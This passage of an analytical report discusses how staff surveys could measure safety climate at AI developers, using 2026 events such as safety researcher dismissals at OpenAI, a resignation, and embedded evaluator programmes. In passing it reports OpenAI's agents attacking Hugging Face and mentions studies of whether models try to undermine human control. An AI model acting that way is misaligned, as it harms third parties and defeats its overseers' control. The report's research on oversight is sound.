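The fictional company is identical in both surveys, so if its average score falls from 3.4 to 2.8, respondents' standards have probably risen by about 0.6 points. If the real company's score falls by the same amount, the drop is little evidence that the company has become less careful. This assumes that people judge a fictional company as strictly as their own, which loyal employees may not do.

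### Do the statements still mean the same thing?

Statisticians test whether a questionnaire works in the same way at two times by looking at several statements about one dimension together. They assume that each answer depends on an underlying climate that nobody can observe directly:

answer = a + b × climate + error

Here b is how strongly a statement reflects the climate, and a is its starting point, which determines how high people score it for any given climate. The analysis proceeds in steps:

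1. Check that the same statements belong together in both surveys.
2. Check that each statement's b is the same.
3. Check that each statement's a is the same.

If the statements no longer belong together, or any value of b has changed, respondents probably understand some of the statements differently. For example, answers to "safety comes first here" might be closely related to answers about chatbot testing in June but hardly at all in October. If only a value of a has changed, respondents are more likely to be judging by a new standard. Suppose that b is 1, a is 0 and the climate is 4 in June, so the average answer is 0 + 1 × 4 = 4. If a drops to −0.5 by October and the climate stays at 4, the average answer falls to 3.5. If all three checks find no change, researchers have better grounds for comparing the averages.

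A serious weakness of the method is that it can detect a shift in one statement only by comparison with others that have not shifted. If Coxon's posts and Amodei's essay made staff stricter about every statement by the same 0.5 points, the analysis would wrongly show a 0.5-point fall in the climate. The fictional cases could reveal such a general shift, so researchers should use them as well. The analysis also needs several hundred respondents to be reliable. Anthropic has enough employees for that, but a single safety team would be far too small.

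Better wording reduces the problem. The survey item "Safety has a high priority here" leaves each person to decide what counts as high. There is much less room for a standard to move with an item such as "In the past three months, my team has delayed a launch because of a safety test", though a team with no launches would need a "not applicable" option.

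## Dismissals and a resignation at OpenAI in October 2026

Three weeks after Coxon left Anthropic, OpenAI fired three safety researchers, who wrote that their dismissals had made former colleagues afraid to speak. A survey of those colleagues might not show whether the researchers were right, because people who are afraid to speak may also be afraid to answer a survey. Their fear could leave the survey score unchanged or even raise it.

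### The dismissals and the letter

The Wall Street Journal first reported on 1 October that OpenAI had fired three members of its safety team, according to *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026). Two of them, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni, had worked on the investigation into how OpenAI's agents came to attack Hugging Face in July. Korbak was the technical contact for METR, which OpenAI had asked to examine the incident independently. The third, Jasmine Wang, was a program manager. OpenAI said the three had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures".

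On 8 October the three published a letter to OpenAI's safety oversight bodies, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own* (Korbak, Wang and Balesni). They denied leaking anything to the press and wrote that they had followed the company's norms at the time. They asked OpenAI to keep working with outside auditors, to preserve people's ability to monitor its models, and to clarify how staff may deal with outside safety organizations.

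OpenAI said in a statement that the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" (ABC News, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, 2026). NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) describes an internal memo in which an unnamed research leader strongly agreed with the letter's recommendations and wrote, "We do not terminate employees for raising concerns." The table compares the two accounts.

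| Question | The researchers | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| What reason did OpenAI give them? | Korbak: how he communicated with METR. Balesni: speaking too much to outside safety groups. Wang: access to an executive's email. | All three broke rules on sensitive information, more than once. |
| Did they break clear rules? | No. Policies for the Hugging Face investigation were still being written. | Yes. |
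| What was the real motive? | Balesni: they had put safety above the company's near-term interests. | A breach of trust. |

Both sides agree that OpenAI fired the three and cited their handling of information. They also agree on some of the conduct. Wang acknowledges that she opened a sensitive email, by accident according to the letter, after the IT department had failed to remove access she no longer needed. Balesni acknowledges sharing materials with outsiders, after removing sensitive details. So the dispute is largely about what the rules allowed.

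OpenAI has not published the evidence it holds that could settle whether the dismissals were justified. CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"* (2026) quotes the company as citing a "thorough investigation", but OpenAI has not named the information or the policies involved. Joshua Achiam, who was OpenAI's chief futurist until July, complained that nobody could judge the dismissals without knowing what kind of information was at issue.

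The claim that colleagues are afraid is also unproven. The three no longer worked at OpenAI when they made it, and they had an interest in portraying their dismissals as harmful. They also wrote that staff could "raise safety concerns and disagree openly" until the week of the dismissals. That statement is more credible because it favours the employer they were accusing.

*Inside the AI industry's grassroots rebellion* (Curi, 2026) supports that description. OpenAI's researchers and other employees said they had helped push the company towards working with state lawmakers on regulation, and Brockman dropped a planned $25 million donation to a pro-AI political group that some researchers had criticized. Employees' willingness to speak up was therefore probably high in September, so it could fall a long way.

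### Robinson's resignation

In an essay in The Atlantic around 3 October, David Robinson wrote that he had resigned because OpenAI's constant rush to release models no longer left room for the necessary caution. He had led the drafting of the company's current safety framework and overseen the safety reports for 12 frontier model releases, according to 爱范儿's Chinese-language article *OpenAI元老的一封离职信，揭开了奥特曼最不想承认的真相* (2026). He thought the problem went deeper than any particular rule. Simon's *Ex-OpenAI safety lead David Robinson warns of 'broken' tech culture* (2026) reports that a week after the essay he told NPR that the "culture is broken".

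OpenAI replied that it was strengthening its controls and slows down when needed, according to Digital Market Reports' *OpenAI Safety Report Leader Resigns...* (2026).

The accounts given by Robinson and the three researchers imply different survey results. The researchers describe a sudden change, so the score for willingness to speak up should have been high in September and lower by late October. Robinson describes a lasting condition, so the score for how the company weighs safety against speed should already have been low in the summer, and his resignation would not necessarily have changed it. Looking only for a drop in October would test the claim in the researchers' letter but not the one in Robinson's essay.

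If the July score for safety against speed had been 4.2 out of 5, the survey might have missed a real problem, or most of Robinson's colleagues might have disagreed with him. The person who has to finish a safety report before each launch sees the rush at its worst, while an engineer on a two-year research project may hardly notice it. Comparing the answers of staff who worked on launches with everyone else's would help distinguish these explanations.

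### What the dismissals should have changed

Safety climate depends on how staff interpret events, so the dismissals could have damaged it even if they were entirely justified. Colleagues who did not know the details had to guess what the three had done wrong. A researcher who exchanged messages with METR every week might have concluded that doing so now put their job at risk.

Three statements would show which conclusion staff had drawn:

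- *I can raise safety concerns inside the company without fear.*
- *I can work openly with outside evaluators without fear.*
- *I know what information I may share with outside evaluators.*

| What staff conclude | Concerns inside | Work with outsiders | Knowing the rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI punished people for their views on safety | Falls | Falls | No clear prediction |
| The rules changed without warning | Little change | Falls | Falls |
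| The three broke clear rules | No change | No change | No change, or rises |

OpenAI could repair most of the damage described in the second row by publishing clear procedures, as the letter recommends. It would be much harder to reassure people who believe that the procedures were a pretext, as in the first row.

If the letter is right, agreement with the first two statements should fall soonest and most among safety staff who work with outside evaluators, because their jobs most resemble those of the people OpenAI fired. It should fall next among other safety staff, and might barely change among employees in sales or finance. For example, researchers could have predicted in writing that the score for raising concerns would fall by at least 0.5 points among safety staff within three weeks, and by less than half as much among other employees.

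Bargaining power might also matter. Curi describes top AI researchers as so scarce that they have enormous leverage over their employers. A scientist whom every competitor wants to hire has less to fear from dismissal than a program manager does, so an average for the whole safety team could hide fear among people in its less sought-after jobs.

If the predicted pattern had appeared, it would have supported the survey and the claim that colleagues were afraid. It would not have shown why OpenAI fired the three employees, because even a justified dismissal can frighten staff if the company explains it badly.

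### How fear can raise the score

In this invented example, 100 employees rate the statement "I can raise safety concerns without fear". Thirty of them choose 2 and 70 choose 4, which gives an average of 3.4. Then the company fires several critics, and half of the 30 who had answered 2 decide that the next survey is not worth the risk. Everyone else answers as before:

(15 × 2 + 70 × 4) / 85 = 3.65

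The score has risen by a quarter of a point because people became more afraid. This is a composition effect, like the one that occurs when critics resign, but it is harder to spot because the 15 people who stopped answering still work at the company and so don't appear in its records of resignations.

Staying away is only one way to be careful. The table shows what happens to the average if those 15 people react differently.

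| What the 15 do | Average | What an analyst could notice |
|---|---|---|
| Answer 2, as before | 3.40 | Nothing |
| Ignore the survey | 3.65 | 15 fewer respondents |
| Skip this statement only | 3.65 | 15 blank answers |
| Answer 3 | 3.55 | More neutral answers |
| Answer 4 | 3.70 | Fewer critical answers |

The last row is the worst case for researchers because the average rises the most while the response rate stays at 100%, so the result looks exactly like a real improvement.

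Silence can also hide a real fall in the average score. Suppose the dismissals worry 20 of the 70 contented employees enough to lower their answers from 4 to 3. If everyone answered honestly, the average would drop from 3.4 to 3.2, but if 15 of the original critics stayed silent, it would be 3.41. An analyst would report no change, although a fifth of the staff had become more worried and another 15% had stopped answering.

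This especially affects questions about willingness to speak up, because answering them honestly is itself a small act of speaking up. Someone who fears retaliation has less reason to avoid a question about workload. Weighting the answers would not fully solve the problem, for the same reason as when critics resign.

Researchers can at least work out how wrong the average could be:

true average = r × observed average + (1 − r) × average of those who did not answer

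Here r is the share of staff who answered. In the example, r is 0.85 and the observed average is 3.65. If everyone who didn't answer would have answered 1, the true average is 3.25, and if they would all have answered 5, it is 3.85. The original 3.4 lies within this range, so the apparent improvement may not be real. The range gets wider as fewer people answer. At a response rate of 45%, roughly the rate among NASA's own staff in 2004, it would span 2.2 points on a five-point scale.

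### Signs that people are holding back

The simplest check is to compare each team's response rate before and after the event. If the rate stays at 80% across the company but drops from 80% to 55% among safety staff, the safety staff's average score is not very reliable. This check is harder to interpret for small teams, because five missing answers in a team of 30 could just as well be due to a deadline or a few holidays.

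Skipped questions are a better sign of nervousness than unreturned surveys, because a busy person is likely to skip the whole survey, while a nervous one may leave blank only the statements about leaders and retaliation. Researchers should compare the number of blanks on those statements with the number on harmless ones, such as satisfaction with office equipment.

People may also answer honestly but leave out their team, their tenure or the name of their employer. At NASA, respondents who did not name their unit were more critical than average, perhaps because they feared being identified. If more employees of an AI developer left out their team after a dismissal, the safety team's average score could rise simply because its critics were no longer counted in it.

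Comparing a survey run by the employer with one run by outsiders can show whether staff are giving reassuring answers. The employer could randomly assign half of its staff to each survey, with the same questions in both. If the average on the employer's survey rose from 3.6 before a dismissal to 3.7 after it, while the average on the outside survey fell from 3.5 to 3.1, the gap would have grown from 0.1 to 0.6 points. The employer's survey alone would have shown a slight improvement.

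Random assignment matters because people with complaints have more reason to volunteer for an outside survey, such as the one by the AI Whistleblower Initiative. Its average might therefore be lower even if nobody was afraid of the employer. This makes a steady gap between the outside survey and the employer's own hard to interpret, though a sudden increase in the gap is more informative.

At OpenAI, though, an outside survey might have frightened people more than an internal one. Korbak reported that OpenAI had told him it was dismissing him because of how he communicated with METR. A colleague who then received a questionnaire from another safety nonprofit might reasonably have wondered whether answering it broke a rule. Staff could also have avoided both surveys, which might have left the gap between them unchanged. The company could reduce this problem by stating in writing, before any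 event, that staff may take part and which topics they may discuss.

Records of what staff did would provide a check that does not depend on anyone answering questions. Altman promised on 12 September to give outside evaluators more access, so contacts between OpenAI's staff and those evaluators should have increased during the autumn. A decline in contacts among staff whose jobs had not changed would fit the letter's account. It could also mean that managers had decided to route all contact through one office, so researchers would have to ask about new procedures too.

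### Several events in the same weeks

An October survey would have been hard to interpret even if every employee had answered honestly, because on 28 September, three days before news of the dismissals, the press reported that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to release in October. Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026) attributed the decision to poor results in alignment tests. KFBK News Radio's *OpenAI Safety Worker Alleges Company's Culture Is Broken* (2026) mentioned the delay alongside Robinson's criticism.

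The shelved release is evidence against Robinson's view, or at least a significant exception to it. A company loses money and prestige when it delays a flagship model, so employees had good reason to agree more strongly with the statement "When a safety test and a launch date conflict, the launch date moves." But one delay doesn't show that the company had stopped rushing. Employees could judge better after OpenAI released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November and they could see how much time the company had given its safety tests.

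In mid-October, the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, also confirmed that it had subpoenaed OpenAI and Anthropic, as CBS News reported in *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026). The inquiry's effect on a survey is hard to predict. Employees might have felt safer raising concerns because a regulator was paying attention. Or they might have put less in writing because investigators could read it later, which could be mistaken for fear of managers.

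| Date in 2026 | Event | Most likely effect on scores |
|---|---|---|
| July onwards | Hugging Face attack and its investigation | Lower confidence in safety methods |
| 12 September | Altman promises outside evaluators more access | Higher trust in leaders |
| 28 September | Reports of the shelved model | Higher safety against speed |
| 1 October | Reports of the dismissals | Lower willingness to speak up |
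| About 3 October | Robinson's essay | Little change, if staff already agreed |
| 8 October | The letter, and Bengio's call to leave frontier companies | Lower willingness to speak up, more departures |
| Mid-October | FTC confirms its subpoenas | Unclear |

Suppose OpenAI's overall safety climate score was 3.5 in July and 3.3 in late October. The dismissals might have lowered it by 0.4 points while shelving the model raised it by 0.2. Or the dismissals might have had no effect, and the summer's security incidents might account for the whole drop. Researchers could not tell from the two scores alone how much the dismissals affected the score.

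Scoring each dimension separately would narrow the possible explanations. The shelved model gave staff no obvious reason to become more afraid, so if the score for safety against speed rose while the score for willingness to speak up fell, two different causes would be more plausible than one. The FTC could still explain the fall, as could anything else that made people more guarded.

A comparison with Anthropic could control for some of these rival explanations, because the FTC's inquiry and Bengio's call concerned both companies. If willingness to speak up fell by 0.5 points at OpenAI and 0.2 at Anthropic, about 0.3 points of OpenAI's decline would be attributable to causes specific to OpenAI. The estimate would be rough, because Anthropic's staff were still reacting to Coxon's resignation, which might have made them more outspoken.

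Daily surveys would have allowed a comparison of people who answered just before and just after 1 October, but this would have been of limited use. With 100 people in each group and a standard deviation of 1, a difference of less than about 0.28 points could easily be due to chance. Including more days would add answers, but the difference could then also reflect reactions to the shelved model on one side of that date and Robinson's essay on the other.

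The best evidence would come from comparing groups within OpenAI. Suppose willingness to speak up fell by 0.8 points among staff who worked with outside evaluators, 0.3 among other safety staff and 0.1 elsewhere. The dismissals would be an obvious reason for such a large difference between the first two groups, while Robinson's essay, the shelved model and the FTC's inquiry would not.

The Hugging Face investigation is harder to rule out, because many of the people who dealt with METR had spent the summer working on it. They had seen up close what OpenAI's agents had done and may have been exhausted or disillusioned before anyone lost their job. A survey in mid-September, between METR's report and the dismissals, would have shown whether their scores were already falling.

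## The cases compared, and a test for the next event

If surveys are already running when an AI developer next closes a safety team or fires a safety researcher, researchers could learn more from that event than from any earlier one. The table compares what a survey would have had to do in each of the five AI cases.

| Case | Type of event | Dimension most exposed | Expected direction | When the change should appear | Main threat to the inference |
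|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's board crisis, November 2023 | Leadership crisis | Trust in leaders | Unclear | Within weeks, perhaps fading by spring | Any result fits one of three readings |
| End of OpenAI's Superalignment team, May 2024 | Closure of a team | Resources for safety | Down | Gradually inside the team, suddenly elsewhere | The score was probably falling already |
| Safety departures since 2024 | Wave of resignations | Trust in leaders | Down among those who stay | Over several months | Critics leave, which raises the average |
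| Coxon's resignation from Anthropic, September 2026 | Public resignation | Willingness to speak up | Probably up, while confidence in safety methods falls | Within weeks | Staff may judge by stricter standards |
| Dismissals at OpenAI, October 2026 | Dismissal of safety staff | Willingness to speak up | Down | Within about three weeks | Frightened staff stay silent or give safe answers |

None of these cases has a known baseline score, though developers survey their staff about other things. Stelling and colleagues found employee surveys mentioned only in xAI's safety framework, and in those surveys staff forecast AI capabilities. According to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees to judge whether a model could replace its entry-level researchers. Adding questions about safety climate to such surveys would take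 little extra work, but 16 people are far too few for a baseline.

Each event except the board crisis directly affected only a small number of people: about 25 members of the Superalignment team, the 14 people in Kokotajlo's count, Coxon, and the three researchers OpenAI fired. Everyone else, including staff at competing companies, learned about these events through publicity. A company-wide score therefore mostly reflects how people reacted to news about colleagues they may never have met.

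The cases differ most in how clearly theory predicts whether a score will rise or fall. A closure or a dismissal should lower a particular score, whereas the board crisis could have moved trust either way. The cases also differ in speed, and a gradual decline is visible only against a long series of earlier surveys. Departures also distort the average to different degrees. The directors who left OpenAI in 2023 would not have answered a staff survey, so their exit could not have changed its average directly, but the researchers who resigned in 2024 probably would have answered one.

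A dismissal is the most promising event for a future test because it is sudden, has a fairly clear direction and removes few people. However, the remaining staff may hide what they think, so researchers have to earn their trust before a dismissal happens.

### Surveys and identifiers

The study would begin with short surveys at a developer that agrees to take part. Effects may fade within months, so monthly surveys are better than quarterly ones. Bergman and colleagues found it hard to imagine a workplace surveying everyone more often than that and still reporting the results back.

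Employees would soon tire of a monthly survey. Researchers could instead divide the staff at random into three groups and survey one group each month. Each employee would answer four times a year, and the company would get 12 readings. About three weeks after an event, researchers would survey everyone and compare each person's answers with their previous ones.

Twelve questions would be enough:

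- two on each of the four dimensions
- two control questions, which a safety event should not affect
- one short fictional case, to detect response shift
- one on how closely the respondent works with safety teams

An outside body, such as a university, should hold the survey answers and give the company only group results. It could assign each employee a random code to follow the same people from one survey to the next, and keep the list of names apart from the answers. The company could supply everyone's team and starting date, so that nervous employees could not drop out of the safety team's average by leaving their team blank.

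The drawback is that a list of names would exist, and a court could demand it. Charnock, Williams and colleagues (2026) warn in *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* that records a developer shares with outsiders may become subject to compelled disclosure. Codes that employees make up themselves avoid this risk, but some people will mistype or forget them. If 15% of the answers could not be matched, a study that needed 118 people would have to recruit 139. Recruiting the extra people is probably worthwhile at a company that has recently fired critics.

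### Written predictions

The predictions that researchers deposit with a third party could look like the table below. The last column is the most useful because it lists in advance what would count against the survey.

| Event | Score that should move | Where it should move most | Result that would count against the survey |
|---|---|---|---|
| The company closes a safety team | Resources for safety falls | Staff who worked with the team | Satisfaction with pay falls just as far |
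| Several safety staff resign within a month | Trust in leaders falls | Safety staff who stay | Their own answers do not change, although leavers blame the leaders |
| The company fires someone who raised safety concerns | Willingness to speak up falls | Other safety staff | Sales staff's scores fall just as far |
| The company withdraws a popular perk | Satisfaction with benefits falls | Everywhere | Safety scores fall too |
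| The chief executive leaves suddenly | No prediction | No prediction | None, so the event does not count as a test |

The perk tests whether a survey measures mood rather than safety culture. If a survey passed both this test and the one for dismissals, it would be hard to argue that it only measures mood.

The document must also define each event, including how many resignations count as "several". Charnock and colleagues discuss the same problem for outside reviews that start after an incident. Triggers are hard to define precisely, many are visible only inside the company, and the company and its reviewers may disagree about whether one has occurred. In a survey study, someone who has not seen the scores should decide whether an event has occurred. Otherwise researchers could declare an event whenever a score fell and overlook events that were not followed by a fall.

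### Control questions

A control question should react to mood but not to safety. Questions about workload or support from supervisors may be poor controls, even though neither is about safety, because the event itself may change the answers. In the Norwegian oil industry, staff who had been through both downsizing and restructuring in 2017 scored 0.33 points lower on Mathisen and colleagues' index of such questions than staff who had been through neither. Closing a safety team could easily increase the workload of those who remain.

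Satisfaction with pay is a better control question, but not always. At a company with listed shares, it may follow the share price, which the same scandal could lower. Researchers should add a second control question, such as satisfaction with the office or the company's benefits.

Answers to the control question also have to be able to change with mood. If answers about the office have been identical every month for two years, their stability after a dismissal is not evidence about mood. Before relying on such a question, researchers should check that its scores fell after some earlier disappointment, such as a cancelled bonus.

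Finding no significant change in the control score is not enough either, because a small survey may have missed a real one. Showing that satisfaction with pay moved by less than 0.15 points in either direction requires the whole 90% confidence interval for the change to lie between -0.15 and 0.15. This takes about 129 people who answer both surveys, under the same assumptions as the sample sizes below.

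### Interviews and records

Even a well-chosen control question cannot show whether the event changed how the company treats safety. Interviews and records can help, if the people who score them have not seen the survey results. A rater who knows that the score for speaking up has fallen will tend to interpret an ambiguous remark as a sign of fear.

Researchers could interview 20 randomly chosen employees every six months and again after an event. Two raters would score the transcripts in shuffled order, with names and dates removed. An employee who mentions last week's dismissals would still reveal when the interview took place. Raters could score the passages about everyday decisions separately, since these are less likely to reveal the timing.

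The most useful records would show how much computing power safety research received and how many of the problems found in safety tests the company fixed before launch. Counts of reported concerns could also help. OpenAI has had an anonymous reporting line since April 2024, so it may already hold 30 months of counts from before the dismissals of October 2026. But the line takes reports of any legal or policy violation, so someone would have to pick out those about safety, ideally without knowing their dates.

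### Comparing one developer with another

Other things will happen in the same month as the event, and a comparison group can help to remove their effects. The usual method is difference-in-differences. *Inference with a single treated cluster* (2020) describes its simplest form as comparing a group's average before and after an intervention with the same difference in unaffected groups:

effect = (affected after − affected before) − (comparison after − comparison before)

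Suppose that willingness to speak up falls from 3.7 to 3.3 at a developer that has fired critics, and from 3.8 to 3.7 at one that has not. The estimated effect of the firings is −0.4 − (−0.1) = −0.3. The two companies may start at different levels, but the estimate is valid only if their scores would have changed by the same amount had the first fired nobody. Researchers cannot observe this directly and can only check whether the two scores moved in parallel in earlier months.

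The comparison group must also be unaffected by the event, a condition other AI developers don't meet. People move between these companies, as Coxon did from OpenAI to Anthropic. Staff read the same posts, and in July 2026 employees of at least four developers signed the same statement on pacing AI. A dismissal at one company can therefore change opinions at another, an effect economists call a spillover.

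In the next example, the dismissals really do lower the score at the first developer by 0.4 points, and nothing else happens.

| Reaction at the other developer | Its change | Estimated effect at the first |
|---|---|---|
| Staff pay no attention | 0 | −0.4 |
| Staff fear that they could be next | −0.2 | −0.2 |
| Staff feel lucky to work where they do | +0.1 | −0.5 |

Spillovers can thus make the estimate too small or too large. A fall of 0.2 points at the second developer could come from fear spreading after the dismissals at the first, or from a government investigation of both, and researchers can't tell which from the score alone. They should subtract the fall if the investigation caused it, but not if the dismissals did. Asking the second developer's staff why their view had changed would help a little in distinguishing the two.

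A software company that does not build frontier AI would be less affected by spillovers, and its staff face much the same job market. But they follow different news, and statements about safety tests and launches may mean something different to them.

Comparing groups within the affected company is usually better. If willingness to speak up falls by 0.6 points among safety staff and 0.2 among everyone else, the difference is 0.4. If the dismissals also frightened everyone else, 0.4 understates the effect on safety staff. This matters less when testing a survey, because the difference still tests the prediction that safety staff would react more strongly.

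### How many people must answer

The number of respondents depends on how small a change the study needs to detect. For two separate samples of equal size, the number needed in each is roughly:

n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × SD² / change²

SD is the standard deviation of individual scores. The value 1.96 corresponds to a 5% chance of a false alarm when nothing has changed. The value 0.84 corresponds to 80% power, an 80% chance of detecting a real change of the stated size.

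Mathisen and colleagues' Norwegian survey provides realistic values. The standard deviation of safety climate scores in its groups ranged from 0.57 to 0.69, so 0.65 is a reasonable assumption. A fall of 0.45 points equals the largest gap between groups, and a fall of 0.15 equals the drop in the average of all responses from 2015 to 2017.

If the same people answer both surveys, their stable differences in outlook cancel out. The formula is then multiplied by 1 − r, where r is the correlation between people's first and second scores, here assumed to be 0.6.

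| Design | To detect a fall of 0.45 | To detect a fall of 0.15 |
|---|---|---|
| Separate samples | 33 in each survey | 295 in each survey |
| The same people twice | 14 | 118 |
| The same people twice, with a comparison group | 27 in each group | 236 in each group |

A large developer could reach most of these numbers with effort. If 60% of staff answer the first survey and three quarters of those also answer the second, getting 118 pairs of answers requires inviting about 260 people.

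Scores based on a single statement require many more respondents. The standard deviation of 0.65 applies to an average of nine statements. Answers to one statement often have a standard deviation of about 1, and detecting a fall of 0.15 would then take about 700 people in each of two separate samples. A 12-question survey with two statements per dimension would require a sample size between these two cases, so it is better suited to detecting large changes in a dimension than small ones.

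Small safety teams are the hardest problem. With 30 answers in each of two separate samples, a study can reliably detect only shifts of at least about 0.47 points, slightly more than the Norwegian gap. Matching each person's answers across the two surveys lowers this threshold to about 0.30. But if 14 of the 30 people resign, as in Kokotajlo's account, only 16 pairs remain and the threshold rises to about 0.41. Without matching, a survey of 16 people, the same number as in Anthropic's survey about its model, could detect only shifts of at least about 0.64.

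These figures treat the team as a sample from a larger population. If all 30 members answer, the average is exact for that team in that month. But their answers would still vary from month to month for trivial reasons, so the thresholds remain a useful guide.

To test whether safety staff reacted more strongly than others, a study could follow 30 safety staff and 300 of their colleagues. It could detect a difference of about 0.31 points between the two groups' changes. Adding another 3,000 colleagues would barely improve its precision, because nearly all of the uncertainty comes from having only 30 safety staff.

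### Many respondents, one company

With these sample sizes, we can conclude that a company's score probably changed, but not that the event changed it. If 5,000 employees of one developer answer before and after a dismissal, they have also all lived through the same product launch, chief executive's speech and share price movement. They therefore count as only one affected company in an estimate of the effect of dismissals.

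Ordinary statistical tests can give far too many false alarms when an event affects only a few units. In *Inference with few treated units*, Alvarez, Ferman and Wüthrich (2025) simulated comparisons between a few affected units and 100 unaffected ones when the event had no effect. A standard test that should have given a false alarm 5% of the time did so 84% of the time with one affected unit, 35% with two and 15% with five.

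The test fails because a single unit gives no information about how much such units vary by chance. The standard formula in effect sets this variation to zero, so almost any difference looks significant. Alvarez and colleagues therefore advise against reporting the usual standard errors for grouped data when a difference-in-differences study has only one affected group.

Variation between months limits how much a larger sample can help, as an invented example shows. Suppose that a company's true average varies between surveys with a standard deviation of 0.1 points, for reasons unrelated to safety. The smallest fall that a study following 118 people over time could reliably attribute to the event would then be about 0.42 points, instead of 0.15. With 5,000 people, it would still be about 0.40.

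Researchers have to estimate this variation from other data, and Alvarez and colleagues distinguish two sources. One is other companies at the same time, which requires many companies and assumes that their scores vary in a similar way. The other is the same company in earlier periods, which requires many earlier surveys and assumes that the company was reasonably stable. *Cluster-robust inference with a single treated cluster using the t-test* (2025) presents a test that relaxes some of these conditions but still relies on an assumption about how the affected group relates to the others.

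A simple version of the second approach is to rank the fall after the event among all the earlier changes. If it is the largest fall among 20 changes, the probability of this happening by chance is 1 in 20, or 5%, provided that each change was equally likely to be the largest. This requires 20 surveys before the event, which would take 19 months if they were monthly and almost five years if they were quarterly. Comparing companies instead would require 19 unaffected developers, but the Future of Life Institute's index covers only nine companies.

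Even 19 months is a long time at a company that doubles in size every year. If the earlier months were calm and the recent ones turbulent, a large fall may be less unusual than the ranking suggests.

### Repeated events

Studying events at several companies would solve much of this problem, because chance movements differ between companies and partly cancel out. With 118 people followed at each company and the same variation of 0.1 points, about eight similar events would be enough to detect an average fall of 0.15 points. In practice, researchers would need a few more, because they would also have to estimate the variation. If five developers took part and each had one suitable event a year, the study would take about two years.

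Repetition also helps to separate a valid survey from a mood gauge. In the earlier example with a control question, the predicted pattern had a probability of 47% with a valid survey, 9% with an inert one and 5% with a mood gauge. Researchers who began by giving the three equal chances were 77% confident that the survey was valid after seeing the pattern once. If it appeared again after a second, independent event, their confidence would rise to 95%:

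0.47² / (0.47² + 0.09² + 0.05²) = 0.95

If it did not appear the second time, their confidence would drop to 66%.

Independent events are hard to find, though. Coxon's resignation and the dismissals at OpenAI happened within about three weeks of each other, and staff at both companies knew about both, so they would count as fewer than two independent tests. Researchers also have to include every event that meets the written definition, because leaving out those that embarrassed companies or produced no clear result would make almost any survey look valid.

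### Could embedded evaluators collect the data?

Outside evaluators have recently begun to work inside AI developers, with access to staff, systems and documents that outsiders do not normally see. They could support a study of this kind. Charnock and colleagues list interviews and questionnaires among the methods such evaluators could use. They prefer a continuous presence but accept regular reviews, with extra ones after major events, in the interim.

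Their recommended minimum scope, however, covers the monitoring of AI agents, restrictions on what agents can do, and the alignment of models. Governance appears only in an appendix of further applications, and safety climate is not on the list. The first programmes have a similar focus:

- In October 2026, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a team from METR had started to receive access like that of employees. METR will publish its risk assessments.
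- In November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four assessors: Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce.
- Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six that will spend four months studying whether OpenAI's models try to undermine human control.
- Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes six weeks of work on OpenAI's alignment tests.

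Six weeks would allow one or two monthly surveys, and four months would allow about four. Neither would provide a usable baseline. Anthropic's arrangement might, because Amodei promised evaluators ongoing access. Access at OpenAI may also be too narrow. Safety researchers told NPR that its programme fell far short of what the company had promised. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomed the choice of assessors but concluded that the pilot did not meet Altman's pledge of employee-level access.

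Staff may not be candid with evaluators who sit in the same office. Charnock and colleagues warn that employees could censor themselves or move sensitive conversations to channels that evaluators cannot see. At OpenAI, staff might be especially wary of METR after Korbak's dismissal.

Dividing the work would avoid some of this. A university could run the survey and hold the answers, while embedded evaluators collected the records and did the interviews. METR has already interviewed key Anthropic employees for a review of the company's risk report, though a study of safety climate would need a random sample of employees. The design also requires that the evaluators not know the survey results, which the university could ensure by withholding the scores until they had finished.

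Both organizations would need the right to publish whatever they found. Charnock and colleagues describe an exit clause that would let a developer block a report and disclose only that a review had taken place. Such a clause may persuade more companies to take part, but it would make a study of repeated events unreliable, because the companies with the worst results would have the strongest reason to use it. OpenAI agreed to let Apollo Research publicly explain the conditions and limits of its work. A survey agreement should go further and, before the first questionnaire goes out, commit the company to publishing the group results after every event that meets the definition.
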